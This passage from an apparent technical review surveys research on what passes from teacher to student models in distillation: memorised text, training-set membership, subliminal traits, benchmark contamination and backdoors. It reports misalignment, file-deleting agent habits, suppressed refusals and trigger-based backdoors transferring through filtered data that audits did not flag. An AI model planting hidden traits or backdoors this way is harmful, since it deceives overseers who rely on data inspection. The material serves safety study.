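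Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, found that distillation reduces memorisation. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million passages of web text. They trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same passages, one by matching the teacher's soft labels and the other by ordinary fine-tuning. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens of it, produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher memorised 0.33% of the passages, the fine-tuned model 0.17% and the distilled student 0.07%. The fine-tuned model therefore memorised about 2.4 times as many passages as the distilled student. On Wikipedia text, it memorised 2.1 times as many.

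The student also inherited very little that was specific to its teacher. Of 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the fine-tuned model had not, the student could recite only 18, or 0.9%. Nearly everything else the student had memorised was repetitive, easily compressed text that the other two models had also memorised. A student from another model family, Qwen-3, inherited more. Of the passages it had memorised, 27% were ones that the teacher had memorised and the fine-tuned model had not.

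Borkar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the training target. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes a model to give the actual next word a probability near 1, even in passages it predicts poorly, so a small model memorizes some of them. A distilled student that can't match its teacher's confidence can learn a flatter distribution instead, and then it won't reproduce the passage.

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that students memorised more of their teachers' training data than models of the same size trained on that data directly. The teachers learned to translate from corpora of 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, and the students then trained on the teachers' translations of the same sentences. The students reproduced the original translations 3.4% more often than the comparison models. They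 were also 57% more prone to a stricter kind of memorisation, in which a model gives the complete original translation after seeing at most three quarters of the source sentence. They still memorised less than their teachers. For English to German, the student's rate on the stricter measure was about halfway between those of the comparison model and the teacher.

Sequence distillation alone doesn't explain the difference. When Borkar and colleagues used it, having the teacher continue each passage from its first 50 tokens, the student inherited 50 of the 1,955 passages instead of 18, but its overall rate was still 0.07%. The amount of original text the teacher passed on is a more likely explanation. The translation teachers reproduced 18.4% of the original translations word for word, so their students trained directly on that text. The web-text teacher could recite only 0.33% of its passages.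 Short translations are also much easier to reproduce than 50 consecutive tokens of web text, and a student that translates better will match more of them without having memorised anything. Such matches may explain some of the 3.4%, but not the 57%, because a model can't properly translate words it hasn't seen.

Even then, inheritance was selective. Dankers and Raunak's students copied very little of what their teachers had translated with low confidence.

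Jagielski and colleagues asked whether an attacker with access to the student can tell that an example was in the teacher's training data. This task, called membership inference, requires much less information than recitation because the answer is only yes or no. They trained the teacher and student many times, sometimes with the example in the teacher's data and sometimes without, to learn how its presence changes the student. The students trained on different data from their teachers. On average, distillation made the attack less accurate, but some examples got almost no protection. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points for 5% of the examples.

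Jagielski and colleagues could tell with 73% accuracy whether a photograph of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training data, against 50% for guessing, using only the predictions for ten other images. Just two of the ten showed birds. Most of the others had similar red tones, and training on the parrot made the teacher rate them as slightly more bird-like. Behrens and Zdeborová found the same mechanism when they deleted a class from the labels, in which information the teacher memorizes about one example affects the small probabilities it assigns to others.

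Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, measured two kinds of leakage, membership and recitation, in the same language models. They split a set of instructions and answers equally between teacher and student and compared six distillation methods. Membership was easiest to detect for creative writing, brainstorming and general questions, and hardest for classification, summarisation and questions about a supplied text. Recitation, however, was highest for classification and questions about a supplied text, possibly because those answers tend to be short or to repeat the prompt.

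| Experiment | What the student trained on | What counted as leakage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borkar and colleagues | The teacher's own training text, with soft labels | Reciting 50 tokens exactly | 2.1 to 2.4 times less than ordinary fine-tuning |
| Dankers and Raunak | The teacher's translations of its training sentences | Completing a translation from part of the sentence | 57% more than ordinary training |
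| Jagielski and colleagues | Different examples, with soft labels | Detecting that the teacher had trained on an example | Almost no protection for some examples |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different instructions | Both detection and recitation | The two disagree between tasks |

The results are therefore compatible, since a student can be unable to reproduce a passage and still provide evidence that its teacher was trained on it. Whether a developer should worry about the text being extracted or about its presence in the training data being revealed depends on the secret. For example, the presence of someone's medical record in the training data can be sensitive even if nobody can extract a word of it.

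Zhang and colleagues found that membership was easiest to detect after training with forward KL and hardest after reverse KL. Reverse KL gives little weight to tokens that the student assigns low probability, so it probably passes on fewer of the teacher's peculiarities. Smaller students also leaked less, but performed worse.

Temperature has opposite effects on the two kinds of leakage. Jagielski and colleagues set their attack to wrongly flag one in a thousand of the examples the teacher had not trained on. Lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 then cut the share of the teacher's training examples that the attack caught to about a quarter, which agrees with the experiments on random facts. Borkar and colleagues, however, found that raising the temperature reduced recitation, probably because their student trained on the same passages it might memorise. A higher temperature flattens the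 target, which puts less pressure on the student to learn the exact next word, but it also amplifies the small probabilities that contain traces of everything else the teacher has memorised.

Removing passages from the transfer set is a more direct way to reduce recitation. Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 passages their student had memorised and distilled a new student from the same teacher, which had trained on all 706. The new student memorised four passages. A developer would have to identify the risky passages before training, but that seems feasible for this kind of text. A simple classifier that used only how well a passage compresses and how predictable it is to the teacher identified every memorised passage in its test set, with few false positives.

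## Traits and abilities passed on through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025) found that a language model can pick up its teacher's traits from text with no visible connection to them, such as lists of numbers. They named this subliminal learning. Their language-model students trained only on sampled text, so they never received the small probabilities that leaked random facts in the previous section.

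### A preference for owls

In the main experiment, the teacher was a language model prompted to love owls. It wrote continuations of number sequences, such as "285, 574, 384". A filter discarded every answer that broke a strict format, so no words remained. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, without the owl prompt, on the filtered sequences and asked it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

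The student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the version of the work published in Nature in April 2026. The comparison with this control shows that most of the effect came from the teacher.

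Misalignment, here a general tendency to give harmful answers, passed to students in the same way. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers became misaligned even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Those trained on its worked solutions to maths problems also gave misaligned answers, although Cloud and colleagues kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. Students of aligned teachers did not give misaligned answers. Preferences also passed through computer code.

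The evidence suggests that the traits did not pass through hints the filters missed. The researchers asked language models to detect the traits in the data, both by classifying it directly and by learning from examples in a prompt, and neither method worked reliably. They also read many examples by hand and found nothing. The better evidence is that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the trait to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to Qwen2.5, a model from another developer. If the numbers contained an ordinary hint about owls, Qwen2.5 should have been able to learn from it too.

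GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because both were developed from the same earlier checkpoint, as Cloud and colleagues suggest. The Nature version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore states more broadly that the teacher and student need the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

### One small step toward the teacher

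Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. It covers a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher and takes one small training step. The proof for squared error takes only a few lines.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and suppose the teacher's training has moved it by a small amount D, to θ₀ + D. Write f(x; θ) for the model's outputs on an input x. The Jacobian J is the table of derivatives that gives the change in each output for a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs are then approximately

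f(x; θ₀ + D) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J D

The student starts at θ₀ and trains to reduce the average squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's:

L(θ) = ½ E‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀ + D)‖²

At the start the gap is −J D, so the gradient of the loss is −E[JᵀJ] D. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the student by

S = η E[JᵀJ] D

The inner product of this movement with the teacher's is

D · S = η E[‖J D‖²] ≥ 0

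The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's can't be negative, because it is an average of squares. It is zero only if, to this order of approximation, the teacher's movement doesn't change its outputs on any of the inputs. Otherwise the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whether the inputs are photographs, number sequences or noise.

The same calculation shows why the student can pick up a trait from the teacher. Suppose the teacher acquired the trait through one small training step of size ε on some trait loss, so that D = −ε∇L_trait. The student's step S then changes the trait loss by about −(D · S)/ε, which is zero or negative. So imitating the teacher on unrelated inputs either strengthens the trait slightly in the student or leaves it unchanged.

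For a language model, the matrix becomes E[JᵀΛJ], where Λ depends on the model's token probabilities, and the inner product still can't be negative. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives this version and shows that training on sampled tokens gives the same step on average, with added random error.

A student can move partly in the teacher's direction and still copy very little of what the teacher learned. For example, a model might have two weights, with outputs on the transfer set that respond strongly to the first and weakly to the second, so that E[JᵀJ] has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the teacher's weights moved by 1 and 10, one step with η = 1 moves the student's by 1 and 0.1. The student has copied all of the first change but only 1% of the second. If the matrix stayed the same, it would take 100 steps to recover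 63% of the second change. A trait that depended mainly on the second weight would barely show after one step.

The theorem also does not cover the rest of training. J changes as the student's weights change, and a later imitation step could move the student away from the trait. The argument assumes that the student and teacher have the same starting weights. If they did not, the gap between their outputs would reflect every difference between them, not just D, and the approximation in the first line would no longer hold. Transfer might still happen, but the argument would not guarantee it.

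### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a small digit classifier, the experiment most relevant to off-task abilities. The student learned to classify digits even though it received no images of digits and no outputs for any digit. Hinton and colleagues' student had at least seen other digits.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three auxiliary outputs that correspond to no digit. The teacher trained on 50,000 labelled digit images, with a loss that used only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and trained on 60,000 images of random noise to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs.

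The students started with no knowledge of digits. On real digits, they averaged 55.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, and ranged from 26% to 76% across seeds. If the teacher scored about 95%, the average student closed roughly half of the gap between guessing and the teacher's accuracy.

The explanation probably lies in the layers that the outputs share. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the digit outputs and the auxiliary outputs as two separate heads that interact only through the layers below them. The teacher's training changed those layers to tell digits apart, but did not train its auxiliary head. The teacher's three auxiliary outputs therefore combine its hidden features using weights that the student's auxiliary head already has. To match those outputs, the student has to change its hidden layers in a similar way. The student's digit head is never trained, but it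 is identical to the one that the teacher's hidden layers first adapted to, so it can make some use of the new features.

Kitkana and Arora then tested whether the one-step argument holds over a full run. At each step they compared the imitation gradient with the gradient that would have improved digit classification. The two pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.0075. When they removed the shared component from every step, the student matched the auxiliary outputs just as well, but its accuracy fell to 10.1%, the same as guessing. A very small bias, repeated over the whole run, therefore accounts for essentially all of the transferred ability.

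Liminal training, a proposed defence, did little to stop the transfer. It penalises the student for departing from its starting outputs, strongly at first and then gradually less. Students trained this way still reached 49.0%, because they acquired the ability later, as the penalty faded.

### How a language model picks up the trait

Researchers disagree about what happens in language models, where the student trains on sampled tokens, often with most of its weights frozen. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different biases would write different next tokens. For example, a teacher that loves owls might continue a sequence with 417 where one that loves cats would write 418. When Schrodi's group left these tokens out of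 the training loss, the effect vanished.

Blank and colleagues propose that a student acquires a trait such as a love of owls by learning a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They averaged a model's activations under a prompt to love cats, subtracted the average under a neutral prompt, and called the difference the teacher's vector. As the student trained on the teacher's numbers, its activations shifted in a direction increasingly similar to this vector. In a student whose teacher had not been prompted to love cats, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

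Blank and colleagues also intervened on the vector directly. When they steered an otherwise unmodified model with the teacher's vector and gave it no cat prompt, it wrote numbers that passed on the preference. Numbers from a model with the cat prompt but without the vector passed on almost none of it. In the finished student, undoing the learned shift removed more than half of the preference, and the rest is unexplained.

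The vector also helps to predict which traits pass. Across 16 animals, students of Qwen2.5 generally picked up the preferences that the vectors could make Qwen2.5 express, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The vectors for four animals had no effect, and none of those preferences passed. This suggests that a trait can pass only if the base model can already express it when steered.

Chen and colleagues used steering to explain why these experiments need so many examples. They steered the teacher with a known vector, trained only a vector in the student, and compared the two. The student recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred number sequences when it learned from the teacher's full probabilities, but fell well short even after tens of thousands when it learned from sampled tokens. The first training step was nearly the same in both cases and was poorly aligned with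 the teacher's vector, as the two-weight example would suggest. Recovering the weakly expressed parts of the vector takes many more steps, which also amplify the random error from sampling. In the two-weight example, the error variance in the second weight would eventually be 100 times that in the first. With 500 sequences, the student was at its best after 100 steps and then got worse, while with 8,000 it kept improving until step 880.

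Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributing the effect to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions it can change the model in. They found that preferences passed best at intermediate ranks, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and not at all when they trained every weight.

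The effect also depended on the prompt. One Qwen2.5 student named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 50.4% of the time when the test prompt opened with the same standard line about being Qwen as the training prompt, but only 12.9% of the time without that line. A developer who tested such a student without the line could conclude that nothing had passed. In other tests, activating the add-on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, and activating it everywhere else recovered almost none.

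Blank and colleagues likewise saw no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of an optimiser such as Adam, which sets a separate step size for each weight. But later papers suggest that these conditions make transfer harder without preventing it. George Morgulis and John Hewitt's *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer with all weights trained, and also with plain gradient descent after a search for suitable settings, though from teachers with a specially strengthened vector. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) obtained transfer when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent in Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters. So "artifact" is too strong a word. LoRA makes the effect easier to produce, but a developer can't rule out transfer by avoiding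 LoRA.

### Students with different starting weights

Tang and colleagues also tested the shared-starting-point condition more finely than a comparison of GPT with Qwen allows, using Pythia models that differ only in their initial random weights, only in the order of their training data, or in both. They gave teachers a favourite animal, trained students on the teachers' numbers under many settings, and counted the students that scored higher than every control student.

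| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

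In every row, far more students succeeded than chance would produce, so a shared starting point isn't necessary, though it has the largest influence on the size of the effect. Most gains between different models are small, although one student with different initial weights and data order gained 61 points. The method searches for any combination of settings that works, so a developer using one set of settings would usually see a much smaller gain.

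The experiments also give conflicting evidence about which property of the numbers carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect in earlier work, which suggests that their order matters. Tang and colleagues instead measured how often the teacher used each number, then generated new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In some models, therefore, how often the teacher uses each number is enough to carry much of a preference.

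Truncating soft labels might keep memorised facts from passing to the student, but it did not stop preferences from passing. Tang and colleagues found that keeping only the 5 to 30 most likely tokens in on-policy distillation made the transfer of preferences stronger. Removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced this transfer but did not eliminate it.

### Unsafe behaviour in distilled students

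In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) looked for the transfer of harmful habits between agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher to delete files and accounts when milder options existed. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, and the researchers discarded every plan that contained a word such as "delete" or "purge" or named a destructive tool. The test tasks were ambiguous, such as dealing with a suspicious file. In one version of the test, the agent only chose an action. In the other, it could investigate first, and its actions took effect.

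| Model tested | Chose a destructive action first | Destroyed something when actions took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on the same tasks with reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Distilling from a harmless control teacher raised the first-column figure to 16.4%, because the training taught students to commit to an action at once. The control closest to the deletion-prone teacher is the teacher with reversible actions. Compared with that control's student, the deletion-prone teacher's students scored about 29 points higher in the first column and 23 points higher in the second. Results varied greatly between training runs, with first-column figures of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% for the three deletion-prone students.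 Qwen students of the same Llama teacher averaged 25.5% over three runs, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen, but one of the runs scored below 16.2%.

The filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans, and almost none of the controls'. Dang and colleagues point out that the choice of surviving plans could pass on the habit, even if each plan looks harmless. A language model that audited the filtered plans found one further problem in 1,200 plans, and removing it did not reduce transfer.

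*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a teacher's weakened tendency to refuse harmful requests passes to its students. The researchers suppressed refusal in the teacher by adjusting its activations, then trained students from the same base model on its answers to about 1,000 harmless prompts. They then counted harmful answers to 100 dangerous requests. The transfer ratio is the share of the teacher's increase in harmful answers that also appears in the student, corrected using a control with an unmodified teacher.

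| Base model | Teacher's harmful answers | Student's harmful answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

Students of unmodified teachers gave harmful answers 2% of the time for Llama and 6% for Qwen. The highest Llama ratio is less reliable than the others because 19% of that teacher's outputs were garbled. König and colleagues didn't try adjustments in random directions, so some of the students' loss of safety may come from disturbing the teacher in any direction.

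### From traits to capabilities

These results are a poor guide to how much knowledge would pass in the same way. A student that comes to prefer owls already had information about owls. The agents could already delete files, and Llama-2 must have been able to write harmful answers before it started doing so. Each student needed only a push toward something it could already do, and Blank and colleagues' steering results suggest that traits don't pass unless the student already has something to build on. Picking one favourite from 16 animals takes 4 bits of information, but the answers to 198 four-option exam questions take up to 396 bits, which a single push in one direction is unlikely to supply.

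A push of that kind can still be dangerous. If a student has hazardous knowledge from its own earlier training but tends to refuse requests for it, weakening that tendency makes the knowledge available, even though none of it came from the teacher.

The theorem applies to both traits and abilities, since D covers everything that the teacher's training changed. Whether a capability transfers depends on how strongly that change affects the teacher's outputs on the transfer set. A prompt to love owls may shift the model's activations on every input, including number sequences. But learning a fact about one chemical reaction might hardly alter the teacher's numbers, and Chen and colleagues' analysis implies that recovering such small changes from sampled text is slow and very noisy.

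The digit classifier is an exception that leaves open whether unrelated data can pass on new abilities, because its student gained an ability it had never had. But that student trained on the teacher's probabilities, started from the same random weights as the teacher, and had to learn only one compact skill. A language model distilled on sampled text learns from the text instead of the probabilities, often starts from different weights than its teacher, and nearly always has more to learn. Mansurov and colleagues' attempt to transfer exam performance through number sequences is therefore a more direct test of leaked knowledge than the experiments that transfer a preference for owls.

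## Benchmark answers passed on through number sequences

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. A model that has trained on the questions is called contaminated, and its score is a poor guide to its ability. Developers usually check for this by searching the training data for the questions. That search would find nothing if a student had learned the answers from a contaminated teacher while training on other text.

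*Data Laundering* (Mansurov, Sakip and Aji, 2024) showed that benchmark answers can pass from teacher to student when the student learns from the teacher's scores. Mansurov and Aji later worked with others on the 2026 study that tried to pass on exam performance through number sequences.

### A science exam learned from medical questions

The teacher in *Data Laundering* was a version of BERT, an early language model, cut down to two layers. The researchers trained it on the answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 GPQA questions, until it scored 95.45%. The student, also a two-layer BERT, learned to match the teacher's scores for the answer options on 20,000 medical exam questions from a collection called MedMCQA. Its training included no GPQA questions, but it answered 73.94% of them correctly. A model trained on the medical questions with their correct answers and no teacher scored 25.76%,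 about the same as guessing among four options. The student closed 69% of the gap between that model and the teacher. OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 77.3%.

A two-layer BERT can't do graduate-level science, so the teacher had memorised the right answers. To a model this small, each answer is about as arbitrary as the random labels in Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, and the student probably recovered the answers the same way.

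The researchers then replaced parts of the medical questions with meaningless characters. Each score comes from a single run.

| What the student trained on | GPQA score |
|---|---|
| Medical questions, unchanged | 74.75% |
| Real questions, random characters as answer options | 56.57% |
| Real questions, identical answer options | 50.00% |
| Random characters as questions and options | 48.99% |
| One repeated letter as every question and option | 28.65% |

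Mansurov, Sakip and Aji also count the 28.65% score as leakage, but a model that guessed on all 198 questions would score at least that high about one time in eight. The other scores are far too high to come from guessing.

Leakage also persisted when the teacher had little influence on training. The student still scored 48.48% when a tenth of its loss came from the squared difference between its logits and the teacher's, and the rest came from the correct medical answers. With the KL divergence in place of the squared difference, it scored only 32.32%, perhaps because the KL divergence gives very little weight to improbable answers. The researchers also made each student the teacher of the next one. The fifth student in the chain scored 72.22%, so a developer's model could inherit a contaminated score from a model several generations back.

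Newer designs leaked less. A two-layer GPT-2 closed 22% of the gap. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 39.39%, although its teacher had memorised the whole test. The researchers didn't report a score for a Llama student trained without a contaminated teacher, so it isn't clear how much of the 39.39% was leakage.

Later work suggests that the BERT result is unusual. Luo, Vázquez and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, tested for the same effect on eight classification benchmarks and found a statistically significant gain in only two cases. They conclude that distillation mostly removes contamination. More contamination leaked to the students when the training questions were less like the test questions. *Data Laundering* is an extreme case, because its students were trained on medicine and tested on graduate-level science.

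In *Data Laundering*, however, the more similar of two transfer sets leaked more. Students trained on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams that resembles GPQA much less than the medical questions do, scored 69.16%. Both findings could be right. If the training and test questions are alike, a clean student already does well, so contamination adds little. But where there is room for a gain, a memorised answer may leave clearer traces in the teacher's scores on similar questions.

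### Teachers trained on GPQA and ARC-Challenge

In the 2026 study, Mansurov and colleagues used newer language models and tested whether sampled text was enough to pass on benchmark answers. They trained two teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Each teacher had a same-origin student and a smaller one from the same family, Qwen3-0.6B or Gemma-2B. The researchers trained every weight in every model, so LoRA can't explain the results.

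The teachers then produced the transfer sets, each containing 3,000 texts. These were either continuations of number lists or answers to open questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. No text included a benchmark question, option or answer. For each kind of text, one student trained on the text itself (sequence distillation) and another on the teacher's logits for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. The researchers shuffled the answer options between training and testing, so a teacher could not succeed by memorizing the letter of each correct answer.

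| Benchmark | Student | Teacher | Student before | Numbers, text | Numbers, logits | Dolly, text | Dolly, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 56.57% | 24.20% | 27.27% | 26.26% | 27.27% | 29.80% |
| GPQA | Qwen3-0.6B | 56.57% | 26.26% | 29.80% | 29.29% | 31.31% | 29.80% |
| GPQA | Gemma-4B | 64.65% | 29.29% | 31.31% | 28.79% | 35.86% | 35.86% |
| GPQA | Gemma-2B | 64.65% | 25.25% | 29.29% | 28.28% | 29.80% | 28.79% |
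| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-1.7B | 80.63% | 73.72% | 76.79% | 76.62% | 77.99% | 78.16% |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-0.6B | 80.63% | 50.00% | 56.31% | 55.46% | 57.25% | 56.66% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-4B | 88.57% | 89.42% | 89.25% | 88.91% | 90.19% | 89.25% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2B | 88.57% | 77.82% | 77.99% | 77.65% | 78.16% | 76.88% |

Fifteen of the 16 GPQA scores rose, as did all eight ARC scores for Qwen students. With text made only of numbers, Qwen3-0.6B closed 12% of the gap to its teacher on GPQA and 21% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 17% and 24% with Dolly text.

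No Gemma student's score on ARC-Challenge changed by as much as one point. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the students had little room to improve. That fits Gemma-4B but not Gemma-2B, which started almost 11 points behind its teacher. A simpler explanation is that the teacher, Gemma-4B, had no measurable gain to pass on, since it scored slightly lower after its ARC training than before.

### How much of the gain came from the teacher

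The GPQA gains are small for a test of 198 questions. All four students started close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, and a model that guessed would usually score between 19% and 31%. Fourteen of the 16 scores after distillation are in or barely above that range. The exceptions are the two Gemma-4B students that trained on Dolly, at 35.86%.

Mansurov and colleagues ran a clean-teacher control for Qwen3-0.6B, using the original Qwen3-1.7B as the clean teacher.

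| Benchmark | Channel | Student of clean teacher | Student of trained teacher | Lead in points | Lead in questions | Share of the gap after the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Numbers, text | 28.28% | 29.80% | 1.52 | 3 of 198 | 5% |
| GPQA | Numbers, logits | 28.28% | 29.29% | 1.01 | 2 | 3% |
| GPQA | Dolly, text | 26.26% | 31.31% | 5.05 | 10 | 17% |
| GPQA | Dolly, logits | 25.76% | 29.80% | 4.04 | 8 | 13% |
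| ARC-Challenge | Numbers, text | 47.44% | 56.31% | 8.87 | 104 of 1,172 | 29% |
| ARC-Challenge | Numbers, logits | 51.96% | 55.46% | 3.50 | 41 | 11% |
| ARC-Challenge | Dolly, text | 49.23% | 57.25% | 8.02 | 94 | 26% |
| ARC-Challenge | Dolly, logits | 48.98% | 56.66% | 7.68 | 90 | 25% |

A lead of three questions on GPQA is no evidence that number sequences passed on anything. Assuming the two students' errors are independent, a lead would have to be about 9 points, or 18 questions, to be unlikely to arise by chance. None of the GPQA leads is close to that size, although the Dolly results are consistent with some leakage.

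ARC-Challenge has almost six times as many questions, so a lead of about 4 points is enough. Three of the four leads are roughly twice that size. In the number-text row, the lead of 8.87 points is larger than the student's gain of 6.31 because distillation from the clean teacher made the student worse. A developer would see the gain, while the lead estimates how much the teacher's ARC training contributed.

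Results also vary between training runs, and each of these comes from one run with one random seed. The two students trained on numbers from the clean teacher differ by 4.5 points on ARC-Challenge, although neither could have learned anything about ARC from its teacher. A lead of 8 or 9 points is probably real, but repeated runs could change it considerably.

The Gemma students and Qwen3-1.7B have no control. The researchers left out the same-origin pairs because a clean teacher and its student would have identical weights. But a student that trains on its own sampled text can still change, and Cloud and colleagues used this kind of control in the owl experiment.

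### Memorised answers and general skill

The two benchmarks also test for different kinds of transfer. The GPQA teacher trained on 448 questions that include all 198 in the test, so its lead over the original model comes partly from memorised answers. Any of that lead that passed to a student would be contamination. The ARC teacher trained on 1,119 questions and was tested on others, so it had no memorised test answers to pass on. Its students could have gained only something more general, such as knowledge of school science or skill at multiple-choice questions. The evidence that number sequences can carry exam answers is therefore still very weak, and the stronger evidence is for the transfer of general ability.

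Some of the ARC gain may come from better handling of the multiple-choice format rather than new science knowledge. Qwen3-0.6B got half the questions right before distillation, and the test counted only the letter it gave the highest probability. A small model may have learned an answer but match it to the wrong letter. The teacher had been trained on exactly this format, and the student may have picked up the skill of matching answers to letters from it.

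Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found that an answer format can pass to a student without the ability to answer correctly. They trained a teacher to predict the four outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network from its four inputs. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general instructions, and the researchers removed every text containing a digit. Before distillation, the student answered in the required format, four whole numbers, 0.1% of the time. After training on the teacher's text, it always used the format, but its predictions explained none of the variation in the correct outputs.

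When the student trained on the teacher's probabilities instead, its predictions explained 38% of the variation, compared with 92% for the teacher. A linear formula fitted to the correct data explains 27%, so the student had learned part of a function that it could not have known before. This extends the digit classifier result to a large language model, though again only for a student with access to probabilities.

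Sampled text did strengthen a skill that the student already had. The original Qwen3.6 model correctly counted how often a letter appeared in a list of words 27.3% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to do this 97.6% of the time, then trained a student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student reached 44.1%, compared with 26.6% for a student trained on the original model's answers. When LoRA was restricted to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, the student reached 59.8%, closing 48% of the gap to the teacher. These figures are averages of three training runs, so they are more reliable than the ARC results.

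Single steering vectors explained many of the preferences in the previous section, and they can also provide part of a skill. Dubiński and colleagues trained one directly on letter counting, and it raised the original model's accuracy to 48.8%. The training data had no counts above ten, and the model with the vector got none of those right. The best student got 11.1% of them right, so it had learned something slightly more general than the vector could provide.

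The same experiment casts some doubt on the cross-origin ARC result. Nemotron, a student model from another developer, scored 9.5% at letter counting, against 9.3% for its control, even though direct training could raise its score to 80.9%. Qwen3-0.6B is much more similar to its teacher than Nemotron is, since both are Qwen3 models, but Tang and colleagues found only small gains between Pythia models of different sizes. An 8.87-point lead from number sequences is surprisingly large for a cross-origin pair, and the experiment would be worth repeating before anyone relied on the result.

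### Refusals that depend on a trigger

Mansurov and colleagues also tested whether teachers pass on a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Their teachers answered normally without the trigger and refused harmless requests with it. The students trained on the same two kinds of text as before, without being taught to refuse. A language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, and it agreed with human judges on 98% of a sample of 50.

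The table gives the share of prompts containing the trigger that each model refused, for the trigger that passed on most strongly overall.

| Student | Teacher | Student before | Numbers, text | Numbers, logits | Dolly, text | Dolly, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 100.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
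| Gemma-2B | 100.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Students trained on sampled text picked up essentially none of the backdoor. Across all four triggers, they refused 1.72% of the time, slightly less than the original models at 2.19%. Students trained on logits picked up much of it, especially with Dolly text. With one trigger, Gemma-4B refused 85.5% of prompts that contained it but only 4% of those that didn't, so it had learned the condition as well as the behaviour. With the other three triggers, its refusal rate was between 41.5% and 46%.

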